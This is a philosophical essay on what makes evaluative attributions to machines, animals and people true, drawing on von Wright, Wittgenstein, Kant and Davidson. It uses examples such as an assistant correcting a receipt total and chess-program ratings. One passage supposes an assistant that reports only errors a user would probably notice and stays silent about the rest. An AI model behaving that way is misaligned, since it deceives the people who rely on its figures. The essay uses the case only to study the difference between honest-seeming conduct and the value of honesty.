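# Grounds and causes in attributing values and character to animals, machines and other non-human agents

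## What makes an attribution true, what supports it and what prompts it

People describe animals, machines and other non-human agents with words they learned to use for other people. They call a dog loyal, a chess program's move brave or a chatbot honest. Philosophers ask what would make such descriptions true, and psychologists study why people make them so readily. The two questions are easy to confuse because the same behaviour can make a description true, be evidence of something unobserved, and prompt the observer to give the description.

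In an invented case, the treasurer of a choir asks an assistant program to add up the year's receipts, and it gives a total of 1,240 euros. She moves on to the concert budget. Two messages later, the program writes that it counted a 60-euro receipt twice and that the right total is 1,180. The treasurer checks and finds that it did count the receipt twice. "That was an honest answer," she tells the choir's secretary, and a little later she adds, "It values honesty."

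### Four relations in one exchange

The *ground* of a judgement is a fact that makes the judgement true. The ground of "that was an honest answer" is plausibly that the program accurately reported a real error when silence would have left the treasurer with a false figure. *Evidence* is a fact that makes a claim more probable, such as the saved transcript or the secretary's memory of having read the message over the treasurer's shoulder. The *cause of the conduct* is whatever produced the message, which might be a routine that recomputes old sums when a later calculation uses them, or training in which people rewarded corrections. The *cause of the attribution* is whatever produced the treasurer's remark. This surely included reading the message, and perhaps also its apologetic wording and her relief that the mistake came out before the audit.

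In the story all four are present, but small changes could leave some without the others. Suppose the treasurer closed the window before the message arrived and the system kept no record. The program still sent an accurate admission, so the ground is there, but nobody has evidence of it and nobody judges anything. Or suppose the transcript exists, but the original total was right and the program confessed to a double count that never happened. Anyone who reads the transcript without the receipts has evidence that the program owned up to a mistake, but the ground is missing. Or suppose the treasurer is in a good mood, likes the program's tone, and calls it honest before it has corrected anything. Her remark has a cause, but so far no ground or evidence.

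The cause of the conduct is the hardest item to separate from the rest, since conduct always has some cause. Still, the cause can be present without the rest. The same recomputing routine might run overnight in an unattended test, misread a receipt and "correct" a total that was right, with nobody keeping the output. The cause can also change while everything else stays the same. If training took the place of the routine, the receipts, the message and its accuracy could all be exactly as they were. A *non-causal description* of the program's conduct is an account of what it did, in what circumstances and how often, that leaves out what produced it. Drawing these distinctions is much easier than settling whether such a description can by itself make an evaluative judgement true (a judgement that rates something, with a word like "honest", "cruel" or "good").

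Sometimes one fact fills two of these roles. The program's admission helped cause the treasurer's remark and is also its most likely ground. Some philosophers build a link of this kind into their theory of ethics. According to Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, Cornell realists hold that moral properties are natural-kind properties that causally regulate people's use of moral terms. Brogaard and Slote think the position is unworkable. Even a Cornell realist can allow that a particular speaker says "honest" one evening because of a pleasant tone, since a property can regulate a word's use in general even if many individual uses have other causes.

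Writers use these terms differently. Lawyers use "grounds" to mean evidence, as in "grounds for suspicion", while metaphysicians use "ground" to mean what makes something so. The word "reason" is even less consistent. When Penco and Vaccarezza (2023), in *Wittgenstein's Non-non-cognitivism*, write that judgements of human action require reasons, they mean justifications that a speaker can offer. When Kuusela, in *Wittgenstein and the unity of good*, discusses a husband's reason for saving his drowning wife, he means the husband's motive. Below, "ground" keeps the sense given above, and a *reason for judging* is a consideration that a speaker offers or relies on for a judgement. It may state the ground ("it told me about a real mistake") or only a sign of the ground ("the secretary saw the message"). A *motive* is what moves an agent to act.

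### Rating an answer and attributing a value

The treasurer went from judging a piece of conduct ("That was an honest answer") to attributing a state to the program ("It values honesty") without noticing, as most people would.

The rating concerns a finished event, so if the program misleads her next week, that alone does not make tonight's answer dishonest. Having a value means caring about something in a way that guides choice, rather than merely acting as if one cared. Theories differ over what a system must have inside to care in this way. One assistant might report every error it finds, while another reports only those the user would probably have found anyway. Given the choir's receipts, both would send the same message, and the transcript alone would give no reason to call one answer more honest than the other. But the second assistant does not value honesty, because it stays quiet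 about errors the user would probably miss. An agent that does value honesty may also give a dishonest answer under pressure.

So the admission can at best be evidence for the value, and its strength depends on how likely the admission would be without the value. Suppose programs that value honesty admit an error like this nine times in ten. If programs without the value do so just as often, because their developers trained them to apologise a lot, the admission should not change anyone's estimate. If they do so only three times in ten, someone who started at even odds should become 75 per cent confident that the program values honesty (0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.3). These figures are invented, and for real systems the rate among programs without the value is usually the hard one to find.

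Grammar gives a further reason for care. Penco and Vaccarezza start from a distinction that the philosopher Peter Geach drew in 1956. A red book is a book, and it is red. "Small" does not split off in this way: something can be small for one kind of thing and large for another. Geach held that "good" always behaves like "small". John may be a good pianist and a very bad man, so from "John is a good pianist" nobody may conclude that he is good, full stop. By the same logic a good answer from a program does not add up to a good program. (It is less clear that "honest" works like this, so the point is safer for "good".)

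Still, some ratings do require something of the agent, and how much depends on the word. "Correct" requires only that the figure match the receipts, which a pocket calculator can manage. "Honest" seems to require at least that the speaker not put forward something it takes to be false, which raises the question of whether the program takes anything to be true or false. Other ratings require still more. Kuusela separates two settings in which children learn to use "good". In one, adults direct the child's own actions (let the other girl play with your toys), and as the child matures, questions about motive come in, such as whether someone acted to do good or only to appear to. In the other, the child hears that a state of affairs is good, for instance that all is well in the kingdom once the evil witch has lost. In this second way, it is good that the choir's accounts are right, whoever or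 whatever put them right. But Kuusela also takes up Michael Stocker's example of a visit to a friend in hospital, where a visitor who came to maximise utility has not done an act of friendship. Calling an answer honest may require less of the program than saying that it values honesty, but still more than calling the answer correct.

### Criterion and symptom

A *criterion* is a feature whose presence counts as satisfying a predicate because of what the predicate means. A *symptom* is a feature that experience has shown to accompany a property but that is not part of what the property is. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who introduced these terms, illustrated them with an example from medicine. If doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, then the presence of the bacillus is the criterion and an inflamed throat is a symptom. He added that speakers often could not say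 whether a feature is a criterion or a symptom without deciding on the spot, and that this need not do any harm. *Wittgenstein and G. H. von Wright's path to The Varieties of Goodness* (Jakola, 2020) recounts how von Wright later built on the distinction to separate two kinds of test for how well a thing performs.

In lectures at Cambridge in 1932–33, Wittgenstein (1979, *Lectures on Philosophy*) asked whether someone could know an action in all its details and still have to find out by experience whether it was good. If so, the movements that make up the action would only be symptoms of its goodness. He compared this with the elasticity of a rod. One can look at the arrangement of the rod's particles through a microscope, or pull the rod and see how far it stretches. The arrangement is a symptom of elasticity only because the pulling test exists. Wittgenstein held that nothing can be a symptom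 of a property unless the property could also be investigated independently. If there is no separate way to investigate the beauty of a face, then a certain arrangement of colours and spaces is what people mean by its beauty.

In *Wittgenstein's lectures, 1932-33* (2015), a discussion on a philosophy blog, one contributor says that consequentialists might happily accept a pulling test for good actions, which would be to look at what the action brings about. The contributor does not think Wittgenstein took this view, and reads him as leaning towards the view that the relevant characteristics constitute the goodness. This seems to conflict with Wittgenstein's remark that no arrangement is beautiful in itself. The contributor answers that the features do constitute the beauty, but only for a particular kind of thing, since the arrangement that makes a face beautiful would not make a flower beautiful.

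Kuusela (2020), in *Later Wittgenstein on moral good*, argues that for the later Wittgenstein, moral concepts do not pick out a property that good actions have in addition to the non-moral features by which people identify them. The sense in which an action is good depends on which action it is, much as in Geach's treatment of "good". People justify calling an action good by describing it in non-moral terms, and good actions need not all share any one feature. Kuusela calls this view realistic, although it neither adds a special moral property nor reduces goodness to a natural one. "Thick" concepts, such as "honest", describe and evaluate at once. Kuusela thinks the view also seems to apply to them, though Wittgenstein did not develop the point.

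Tried on the choir's receipts, the rod comparison separates the treasurer's two claims rather well. Once somebody has described the double count, the unprompted correction and its accuracy, along with whatever the program "took" to be so, it is hard to think of a further experiment that would reveal whether the answer was honest. The features look like what honesty comes to in a case like this. "It values honesty" is different. There are obvious further investigations, for instance planting errors that no user could detect and seeing whether the program reports them. So for the value the admission may well be a symptom. (A philosopher who thinks that valuing honesty just is a long enough run of such conduct would count the admission as a small part of the thing itself.)

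Others read Wittgenstein differently from Kuusela. *Wittgenstein on Realism, Ethics and Aesthetics* draws on his 1938 lectures on aesthetics to argue that his later remarks on ethics are antirealist and broadly expressivist, combined with a modest conception of truth. On this reading, the treasurer who calls the answer honest is, roughly, expressing an attitude to what the program did. She could still call her judgement true, but only in a modest sense. Penco and Vaccarezza, who work mainly from G. E. Moore's notes on the 1933 lectures, fall somewhere between this view and Kuusela's. On their account, Wittgenstein recognises no ethical facts, yet a judgement of an action can be justified or unjustified. They cite his example of Brahms, who rejected a suggestion to open his Fourth Symphony with two extra chords. The reasons one could give for such a refusal are "in the nature of further descriptions",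 and one can bring a listener to see them by playing other pieces by Brahms. If ethical judgements work the same way, the treasurer's description of the exchange justifies her judgement, but it is not a ground in the strict sense, because there is no ethical fact for it to establish.

A deflationary reading would narrow the gap. Deflationists about facts hold, roughly, that calling it a fact that the answer was honest says no more than that the answer was honest. *Wittgenstein, deflationism and moral entities* (Fairhurst, 2021) examines whether Sabina Lovibond and Mario Brandhorst are right to find this view in the later Wittgenstein. These disagreements matter a lot for whether "ground" is the right word, but less for the choice between symptom and constituent, since neither an expressivist nor Kuusela needs a hidden quality that the movements merely indicate.

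Philosophers also dispute whether Wittgenstein treated "good" as a family-resemblance concept, one whose cases are linked by overlapping similarities rather than a feature common to all. Von Wright and Peter Hacker denied that he did, or should have. James Klagge defends the attribution, and Kuusela agrees with him, while granting that the passage people usually cite from the *Philosophical Investigations* is weak support. The lecture notes are better support, because in them Wittgenstein speaks of a continuous transition from one group of things called good to another, until the later members may not resemble the earlier ones at all. Part of the disagreement is whether the concept can cover new kinds of case. If "honest" extends to new kinds of case by resemblance, speakers can apply it to a program that corrects its own sums because its admission of error is like a bookkeeper's in ways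 that matter to them, and they can reasonably disagree about whether it is like enough.

Even if we accept all of Kuusela's reconstruction, a *non-moral* description of an action can still be *causal*. "She visited him because she missed him" contains no moral word, but it gives her motive, and on a common view her motive is part of what produced the visit. Wittgenstein would have objected, since he thought it a confusion to treat a motive as a cause that the agent sees from the inside. Someone who agrees with him can include motives in the description and still call it non-causal, but anyone who disagrees will have to say, for each evaluative word, how much of the cause a full description must include. For "honest", the description might need to include a fair amount about what the program had registered as true when it sent the message, but nothing about the recomputing routine.

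## A knife and a chess program: judging performance without knowing its causes

A knife has no motives or beliefs, so people can rate one without facing most of the questions that the choir's program raised. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright approached ethics through such ratings. His 1963 book *The Varieties of Goodness* collects uses of the word "good", from good razors and good eyesight to good news and good dinners, and treats the moral use as derived from the others. Its second chapter, *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, covers tools that serve a purpose well and people who are good at some activity.

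### The sharper knife

Someone carving meat says that one knife is better than another and, when asked why, answers that it is sharper. This person wants the slices to be as smooth as possible, and a sharper edge tears the surface less. In von Wright's example, sharpness would be no advantage to someone cutting open the pages of a book.

The answer relies on a causal connection between the sharper edge and the smoother cut, and a logical connection between the smoother cut and the better knife. The carver can learn of the causal connection only from experience, and it may not hold for some materials. But if he wants the smoothest possible slices, the knife that cuts more smoothly necessarily serves him better, and no experiment could show otherwise.

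The carver's judgement that the sharper knife is better is false if that knife does not give the smoother cut. Von Wright calls the wish for smoothness the "subjective setting" of the purpose. The name is slightly misleading, because he holds that the judgement is objectively true or false within that setting. He does not think vagueness changes this. "Good knife" is as vague as "smooth", because a demanding cook will call rough what another cook calls smooth. But "smoother" is not vague in that way, so "better" is not either.

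Suppose the two knives are equally sharp. The carver still says that one is better because it cuts more smoothly, which is what he wants. Something may explain the difference, but he does not know what. According to von Wright, his judgement is true or false just as before. Sharpness explained why the knife cut well, but it did not make "this is the better knife" true.

Von Wright calls the possible fact that would make a value judgement true its "descriptive content", which is what "ground" means here. He separates this content from what people do with such judgements, which is usually to recommend something. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare had put commending at the centre of his account of "good", and *G. H. von Wright's Connective Analysis of Goodness* suggests that von Wright's attention to criteria is an indirect reply to him. The reply, roughly, is that a person who says "this knife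 is better" to recommend the knife is also making a claim that may prove false when someone cuts with it.

Von Wright's vocabulary can mislead readers used to more recent work. He calls sharpness a *good-making property*, meaning a cause of the knife's performance. He admits in a note that one could just as well reserve the phrase for properties logically connected to goodness, and that what matters is to distinguish the two. Later writers often use such phrases for grounds. When Jonathan Dancy, a leading critic of moral principles, speaks of the "wrong-making features" of an action, he means the features in virtue of which it is wrong. In Dancy's sense, the smooth cut would be what makes the knife better.

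A speaker may also have no ground at all. Von Wright imagines a man who prefers a knife because it looks nicer or because it belonged to his grandfather. If he calls it "better" for that reason, he is expressing a liking, not judging how well the knife serves its purpose. The knife's history is then only a cause of the remark. Von Wright notices, though, that a knife that feels pleasant in the hand may help its owner cut more smoothly. In that case the feel is a good-making property in von Wright's causal sense, whether or not the owner realises it. Väyrynen, in *Varieties of Normative Explanation*, makes the same distinction for moral judgements. Someone who asks why Kim was wrong to arrive late normally wants to hear, for instance, that she had promised to be on time, not what led the speaker to judge her.

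### Tests by criteria and tests by symptoms

Von Wright uses Wittgenstein's distinction between criteria and symptoms to distinguish two kinds of test for skills. The results of a *criteria-test* bear logically on how good someone is at an activity, while a *symptom-test* relies on features causally connected with being good at it and can always mislead.

People can test a runner by racing her against others or timing her over a fixed distance. Both are criteria-tests, because being a good runner means running faster than others or covering the distance quickly. They can also measure her body, watch her move and conclude that she must be good at long distances, which is a symptom-test. If she then loses every race and runs slow times, the measurements do not justify still calling her a good runner.

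Criteria-tests can give conflicting results. Von Wright imagines a man who beats the record when he runs alone but regularly loses in competition, perhaps because his nerves fail him. We can say that he is both good and not good at running, or we can treat solo and competitive running as two activities and say that he is good at only one. We can give either description without deciding whether his nerves are the cause.

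With a doctor it is easier to mistake a symptom for a criterion. Brilliant examination results make it likely that someone will be a good doctor, but doctors are ultimately judged by how well they cure the sick, which is what society needs them for. Von Wright leaves open whether an intelligence test score is a criterion or a symptom. It is a criterion if intelligence is whatever the tests measure, as people have often said, and a symptom if intelligence is something else that helps people score well.

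### Rating a chess program

Von Wright uses chess as an example of a skill with a criteria-test, in which a player who invariably or usually beats another is better at the game. A chess program can take the same test, although "chess-player" may not be the right word for it, since von Wright says that calling a person a chess-player normally implies some keenness on the game or some effort to improve. But he also distinguishes being good *as* a such-and-such from being a good one. A heavy-handled knife may be good as a hammer without being a hammer, and a program may likewise be good as a chess-player without being one. "Good at chess" is safer still, since it leaves open what kind of thing is playing.

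Chess organisations summarise results with the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a rating, and the difference *d* between two ratings gives the expected score *E* of the higher-rated side, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

With equal ratings, *d* is 0 and *E* is 0.5. With a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.316, so *E* is 1 divided by 1.316, or about 0.76. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. An expected score is not quite a probability of winning, because a draw counts as half a point. A score of 76 over a hundred games could come from 76 wins and 24 losses, or from 52 wins and 48 draws.

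After a game, each player's rating changes by a constant *K* times the difference between the actual score and the expected one. If *K* is 20, a program with a 200-point lead gains 4.8 points if it wins and drops 15.2 if it loses. Neither formula has a term for how the program chooses its moves. Two programs with the same results against the same opponents end up with the same rating, even if they work on entirely different principles.

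A chess program's *search depth* is how far ahead it looks before it moves. Looking further ahead usually helps, because the program finds replies that a shallower search would miss. But program A might look twenty moves ahead and program B only fourteen, while A badly misjudges the positions at the end of its search. If B scores 76 out of 100 against A and does better than A against everyone else, then B is the better chess program, even though A looks further ahead. Search depth is a symptom of skill and a good-making property in von Wright's sense, as sharpness was for the knife.

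The equally sharp knives also have a counterpart in chess. A programmer changes one number in the part of a chess program that evaluates positions, and over ten thousand test games the new version beats the old one by a clear margin. She has no idea why, but she can still correctly say that the new version plays better.

The rating is a little further from the ground than the results are. Von Wright warns that beating is not necessarily transitive: X may usually beat Y, and Y usually beat Z, without X usually beating Z. Elo ratings lie on a single line and cannot represent this. If three programs play only each other, and A scores 76 per cent against B, B against C, and C against A, each has the same total. The best-fitting ratings are therefore equal and predict an even score in every pairing, which is wrong for all three pairings. In such a case the results still show which program is better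 against which, but the rating summarises them poorly.

A good chess program may be a poor purchase for a school that wants to encourage beginners, if it beats them in fifteen moves. The judgement that it is a poor teaching aid has different grounds from the judgement that it is strong at chess.

### Future games and borrowed moves

So far, rating performance seems to need no information about causes. But von Wright adds that such judgements usually, though not necessarily, include a conjecture about the future. People would hardly call one knife better than another if they meant only how it had cut in the past. If it disappoints them tomorrow, they may say they were wrong to think it better.

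Expecting the program to keep performing this way does not yet require knowing the cause. If it goes on scoring 76 per cent, the later games will confirm the expectation just as the earlier ones confirmed the report. Knowing the cause would make the expectation more reliable. For example, a cook who knows that a knife cuts well only because of a thin coating has reason to doubt that it will stay sharp. But the cause is then evidence about future performance, and a long record can be evidence too.

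Small samples make performance harder to judge than von Wright allows. If two programs are equally strong and never draw, one chosen in advance will still win at least eight games out of ten about 5 per cent of the time. A person who saw only those ten games might wrongly call it the better program. "Usually beats" evidently means more than "has beaten in the games so far". A short match is therefore only evidence of skill, as search depth is, but its weakness is that it has too few games, not that games are the wrong thing to count.

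If someone deletes a chess program right after it wins a match, people still say it was the stronger one, though there are no later results to make this true. The natural answer is that it would have kept winning if it had played more games. This attributes a disposition to the program, a tendency that exists whether or not anyone tests it again, and a record of games does not contain that disposition. One might argue that the program's code is the real ground of the judgment, since the code determines how it would have played.

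A general point about explanation counts against this. Väyrynen argues in *A Wrong Turn to Reasons?* that one fact can determine another without being what the other consists in. If we divide temperatures into hot, warm and cold, being neither hot nor cold guarantees being warm, but being warm does not consist in being neither hot nor cold. The code may likewise guarantee that a program plays well without being what playing well consists in. Väyrynen also thinks an explanation is worse if it is just a long list of alternatives with nothing distinctive in common. Strong chess programs share a tendency to win, but they can differ in almost every line of code, so a list of all the codes that would do the job looks like that kind of explanation.

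Borrowed moves are a more serious problem. Suppose a program gets superb results by secretly sending every position to a much stronger program and playing whatever move comes back. Because the moves come from the stronger program, most people would say that the first program is not good at chess, although the pair is. Similarly, a player who loses on purpose has not shown that she is weak. So results are evidence of a player's skill only if the player chose the moves and was trying to win, and both are facts about what produced the results.

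In the knife example, von Wright says that the carver is judging a causal property of the sharper knife, namely that it gives a smoother cut. The judgement would be false if the smooth slices came only from the carver's steady hand. This is consistent with the claim that a smooth cut is logically connected with a better knife, because a non-causal explanation can cite a causal fact. The abstract of *Grounding and Normative Explanation* (Vayrynen 2013) gives a non-causal explanation of this kind as its example: an act is wrong because it causes pain. The pain is an effect of the act, but the "because" connects the act's wrongness with its ground. So a description that supports the judgement "good at chess" can leave out the mechanism, but it has to identify whose performance it was.

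### Whether the purpose is part of the ground

It seems that the program must have chosen its own moves for its results to count, but this does not look like a further respect in which it plays well. Dancy calls this kind of fact an *enabling condition* in *Moral Particularism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His example is a promise. That I promised to do something counts in favour of doing it, but it may not count at all if someone forced the promise out of me. The absence of force is not itself a reason to do what I promised, but without it the promise would not have been the reason it is. Dancy adds that the promise and the absence of force, taken together, do not make up a further reason.

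A smooth cut is a reason to call a knife good. The carver's wish for smooth slices could be what makes the cut a reason, without being a reason itself, since nobody praises a knife for what its owner wants.

Strandberg, in *Particularism and Supervenience*, doubts that the distinction between grounds and enablers is so deep. He looks for the smallest set of non-moral properties that guarantees a moral property, and he allows that set to include what Dancy would call enablers. By that standard, the ground of "better knife" would include both the smooth cut and the carver's wish for smooth slices, because neither guarantees the verdict alone. Strandberg proposes a pragmatic account of why people still single out one member of the set as what makes the thing good or right. He also reports that Dancy admits he does not know how to draw the line and finds it easy to produce unclear cases. The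 knife example offers some support for Strandberg, because the natural explanation of why this knife is better depends on what the listener already knows. A guest who knows that the carver wants smooth slices needs to hear that this knife cuts more smoothly, while a guest who has watched both knives cut but thinks the carver is after speed needs to hear that the carver wants smooth slices.

Vorobej keeps more of the distinction in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*. He agrees with Dancy that premises can have fundamentally different roles in a moral argument, but he treats enablers and features that strengthen or weaken a reason as cases of a single, more basic relation in which one premise supplements another.

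Whether the smooth cut alone grounds the knife's being better depends partly on a principle metaphysicians call Internality, which says that if A grounds B, then A grounds B in every possible situation where both obtain. Suppose the smooth cut is the only ground. Now imagine instead that the owner uses the knife only to open letters, and that its narrow blade makes it better for that than her other knife. It still carves meat smoothly and is still the better knife, but the smooth carving is no longer why it is better, so Internality would be false. Someone who accepts the principle has to include the purpose in the ground, or else say that "better" means something different in the two situations. *Contingent grounding* (2022) rejects Internality, which would allow the smooth cut to be the whole ground, though only for owners with the right wishes.

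Von Wright's wording suggests the other solution, since he says that "better knife" makes sense only within a given setting of the purpose. If so, the purpose helps to fix which judgement the carver is making, much as the speaker's location fixes what "it is raining" claims. When the owner takes up opening letters, the knife is still better for smooth carving, and whether it is better for opening letters is a new question. This reading suits knives well, because people do split "good knife" into good carving-knife, good paper-knife and so on when the results differ. It seems the most natural of the three, though the choice makes little difference to the role of causes, because the carver's wish is a fact about the carver and not about why the knife cuts as it does. Chess doesn't raise the question of where the user's purpose belongs, since the rules fix what counts as winning.

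Another proposal makes reasons more basic than goodness, so that for the knife to be better is just for it to have features that give people reason to choose it. Väyrynen describes a reason as a relation between a fact, a set of conditions and an action or attitude. For the carver, the fact is that the knife cuts more smoothly, the conditions include what he wants, and the action is picking it up. Someone who puts reasons first must explain why that fact is a reason under those conditions, and can't appeal to the value of smooth slices without going in a circle. Väyrynen thinks the most promising explanations push towards reducing reasons to something non-evaluative, which most supporters of the approach want to avoid. For knives the reduction looks harmless, because we can say that the carver has a reason since he wants smooth slices and this knife gives them. Väyrynen finds the reduction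 much more controversial for words such as "generous" or "cruel", because philosophers dispute whether their descriptive and evaluative parts can be separated.

### Virtues are not skills

Von Wright did not extend his treatment of chess to character. *Virtue*, a later chapter of the same book, begins by denying that a virtue is a skill in any particular activity. A good chess-player has to be good at playing chess, but there is no activity of "couraging" that a brave person has to be good at.

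Brave acts also share no type of result. Killing a tiger and jumping into cold water can both take courage, but they are outwardly very different. Any result of a brave act could also have been achieved without courage, so even killing a tiger is not sure proof of it. In chess, by contrast, a player who keeps winning with her own moves against strong opponents has thereby shown that she is good. Counting brave acts would not help much in judging courage either, because a brave person may rightly decide to retreat, and von Wright says that retreating from danger is never an act of courage.

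Skill and virtue also differ when someone fails on purpose. A strong chess player who deliberately loses to a child is still a strong player, but a bookkeeper who deliberately falsifies a total is not perfectly honest.

On von Wright's account, a person with a virtue has learned to keep some passion from clouding her judgement about what is good or bad for someone. A man who feels no pull towards pleasure is therefore not temperate, even if he always behaves temperately. Von Wright even says that when virtuous conduct starts to look like habit, this is a sign that virtue is absent. By this standard, a program that corrects its sums by routine, with no inclination to do otherwise, would not count as honest, however reliable it was. The standard is open to doubt, since many people would call someone honest who had never felt tempted to lie. Von Wright concedes that he is shaping a concept that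 may not fit everything people call a virtue.

Von Wright's other requirement is harder to set aside. He counts honesty, consideration and helpfulness among the virtues that essentially serve the good of others, and he holds that practising such a virtue requires an interest in someone else's good as well as clear judgement about it. A man who sees exactly what would help his neighbour but does not care is not considerate. A program can be good at chess without caring whether it wins. But if von Wright is right about honesty, a program that reports all its errors may still lack the virtue, because its reports do not show whether it cares about the people who rely on its figures.

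## Kant's shopkeeper: the same conduct from different motives

In *Groundwork*, his short 1785 book on the basis of morality, Kant describes a shopkeeper in a busy town who could overcharge customers who don't know what things cost, but who charges everyone, including children, the same fixed price. Kant agrees that duty requires this and that the customers are honestly served. But he argues that this isn't enough for us to believe that the shopkeeper acted from duty or from principles of honesty, because his own advantage required the same policy. Kant also sees no reason to suppose that the shopkeeper was fond of his customers, and concludes that he acted from self-interest.

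In *Kant's Groundwork*, Velleman presents the example as a contrast between two shopkeepers. One gives correct change because he wants to attract more customers. The other would prefer to shortchange people and refrains only because it is wrong. A customer could not tell from her change alone which of them had served her.

### What a customer can tell from the price

An observer who recorded a week of sales in the shop could establish that everyone paid the same. She would also have to check prices elsewhere, since a shopkeeper may overcharge all his customers equally. If the price passes both checks, it was fair whatever the shopkeeper's motive, and a vending machine's price can be fair in the same way.

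The notebook doesn't show whether he is an honest man. If only his reputation keeps him from cheating, he will presumably cheat when his reputation is safe. The notebook also doesn't show whether his act had *moral worth*, Kant's term for the value an action has because of the principle on which the person acted. Kant places the value in the principle because, he argues, other causes could have produced all the same effects without the will of any rational being. If so, the effects cannot be what is special about acting from duty.

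The shopkeeper's fair prices are also weak evidence about his motive, and invented figures show why. Suppose that in a busy street 99 in 100 shopkeepers who care about honesty charge children the normal price, and so do 95 in 100 who care only about profit. A fair price should raise an observer's confidence that this shopkeeper cares about honesty from 50 to only 51 per cent. Now suppose a stranger who will never return asks for the same goods, with nobody else in the shop. If 95 in 100 of the honest shopkeepers still charge the normal price, but only 20 in 100 of those who care only about profit do, a fair price should raise the observer's confidence from 50 to about 83 per cent.

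Kant would not be satisfied with 83 per cent, because he thinks experience can never settle with complete certainty whether even one action rested on duty alone. Even when a person examines himself as hard as he can and finds no other motive strong enough to have moved him, some hidden self-love may have been "the real determining cause of the will". This is a good argument against certainty, but the stranger's visit is still some evidence. Kant's wording also makes it harder to keep causes out of the description, since he takes a question about the merchant's motive to be about what determined his will.

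### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose we add the motive and say that the merchant charged the child the normal price because he wanted to keep his customers. By the early 1960s many philosophers, often under Wittgenstein's influence, held that such a "because" does not introduce a cause. Donald Davidson argued against this view in a 1963 paper, reprinted as the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

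On Davidson's account, a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude and a belief. The merchant wants to keep his customers and believes that a fixed price will help. Suppose he also thinks it wrong to cheat children and believes that a fixed price prevents it. Each reason makes the policy sensible from his point of view, but he may have acted on only one. As Davidson points out, someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it *for* that reason. To say which reason the merchant acted on, we need the word "because", and Davidson thought the only promising way to explain that word was to say that the reason caused the action.

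Davidson's opponents said that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern, as when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but he thought it left unexplained how the reason and the action are connected. A driver approaching a turn might know that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, yet raise his arm to wave to a friend. Cause and effect also form a pattern, and we often redescribe an event by its cause, as when we call an injury a burn.

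Davidson's claim is more modest than the word "cause" may suggest. It does not require a law that all merchants who want customers keep fixed prices. We can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. The merchant doesn't have to feel an inner push either. Wanting customers may be a standing condition, like a structural defect in a bridge, while the event that triggers the action is his noticing that a child has put a coin on the counter. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, compares this to saying that sugar dissolved because it was soluble and somebody put it in coffee. He also points out that Davidson is arguing from the best available explanation, so the strength of the argument depends on how weak the rival explanations are.

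### Motives as interpretations

In *Intention* (1957), one of the works Davidson argued against, Anscombe wrote that "a motive is not a cause at all." She did not deny that thoughts can cause things. Singh explains in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* that she used "mental cause" for whatever a person would mention if asked what led up to an action, such as a sight, a sound or an image that came to mind. Giving a motive answers a different "Why?" by showing what made sense of the action from the agent's own perspective. When people say that love of truth caused a man to do something, Anscombe takes them to mean that he did it *in that* he loved the truth. Likewise, saying that the merchant fixed his prices "to keep his customers" would tell us what he was trying to do in fixing them, not what happened in him beforehand.

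This still leaves Davidson's merchant with two reasons. Kietzmann identifies the one he acts on by using Anscombe's idea of *practical knowledge*, the knowledge people have of what they are doing intentionally, and why, without having to observe themselves. The merchant acts on the reason that is part of this knowledge, and any other reason he has is one he could have acted on but didn't.

The answer works well when people know why they act, but sometimes they are wrong about it. In Davidson's example, a man poisons Charles, believing that he does it to spare him pain. He also wants Charles out of the way, and he may be mistaken about which motive made him act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* mentions a vain man who chooses a certain shop because it has a mirror, though he is never conscious that this is his reason. If practical knowledge must be something the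 agent could honestly report, it may pick out the wrong reason for the poisoner, and it picks out none for the vain man.

Kietzmann therefore adds von Wright's proposal that the reason someone acted for must agree with how he understands himself and best fit his character and biography. This helps a good deal with self-deception. If a merchant says that he would never cheat a child, but raises his prices whenever the shop across the road is closed, the commercial motive fits his life better than the one he professes. It doesn't agree with how he understands himself, though, so the proposal needs some way to decide between the two requirements when they conflict. The proposal helps less with a merchant who has cared about both profit and fairness all his life. A defender of von Wright might say that there is no further fact about which reason moved him on Tuesday, or that both did. That seems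 right for some mixed motives, but it is hard to believe of all of them.

Hutto (1999) argues against Davidson in *A cause for concern* that calling reasons causes does not tell us how we determine which reason someone acted on. Kietzmann makes the related point that Davidson's own method of interpreting other people is also to look for the reading that best fits their situation and beliefs, and that causes play no part in it. But Davidson can fairly reply that the merchant's biography may be excellent *evidence* that he acted to keep his customers without being the *ground* of that judgement. Von Wright's proposal defeats Davidson only if it is about the ground, and it is much easier to accept as a proposal about the evidence.

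### The climber's grip

Davidson himself supplied the best-known difficulty for causal accounts in a 1973 essay. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. His reasons have caused the movement that they would have justified from his point of view, but he did not let go intentionally or *for* those reasons.

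A shopkeeper is about to overcharge a child when he remembers how much he wants to keep his good name, and that charging the normal price would protect it. The thought flusters him, and he blurts out the normal price from habit. His concern for his reputation caused him to name that price, but protecting it was not his reason for doing so.

An obvious fix is to require that the reasons cause the action in the way the agent had in mind. This handles some cases, such as an example of Daniel Bennett's that Davidson discusses. A man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The death did not happen as he planned. The requirement doesn't help with the climber, because what went wrong happened before there was any action that could follow a plan. Davidson considered adding that the want and the belief must first cause the climber to want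 to loosen his hold, but this wish could unnerve him just as easily. Davidson said he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to count as the agent's reasons for it.

Anscombe's distinction accounts for the climber. If someone asked him why he let go, he would reject the question and say that he hadn't meant to and that the thought had shaken him. He would be citing a mental cause, not a motive. Singh reports that Anscombe thought such cases refuted Davidson's approach, which treats an action as an event plus something separate that brings it about. But the climber shows only that a person's reasons can cause what he does without his acting on them, not that he could act on a reason that made no difference to what he did. Davidson kept the causal view and gave up only the hope of a complete definition.

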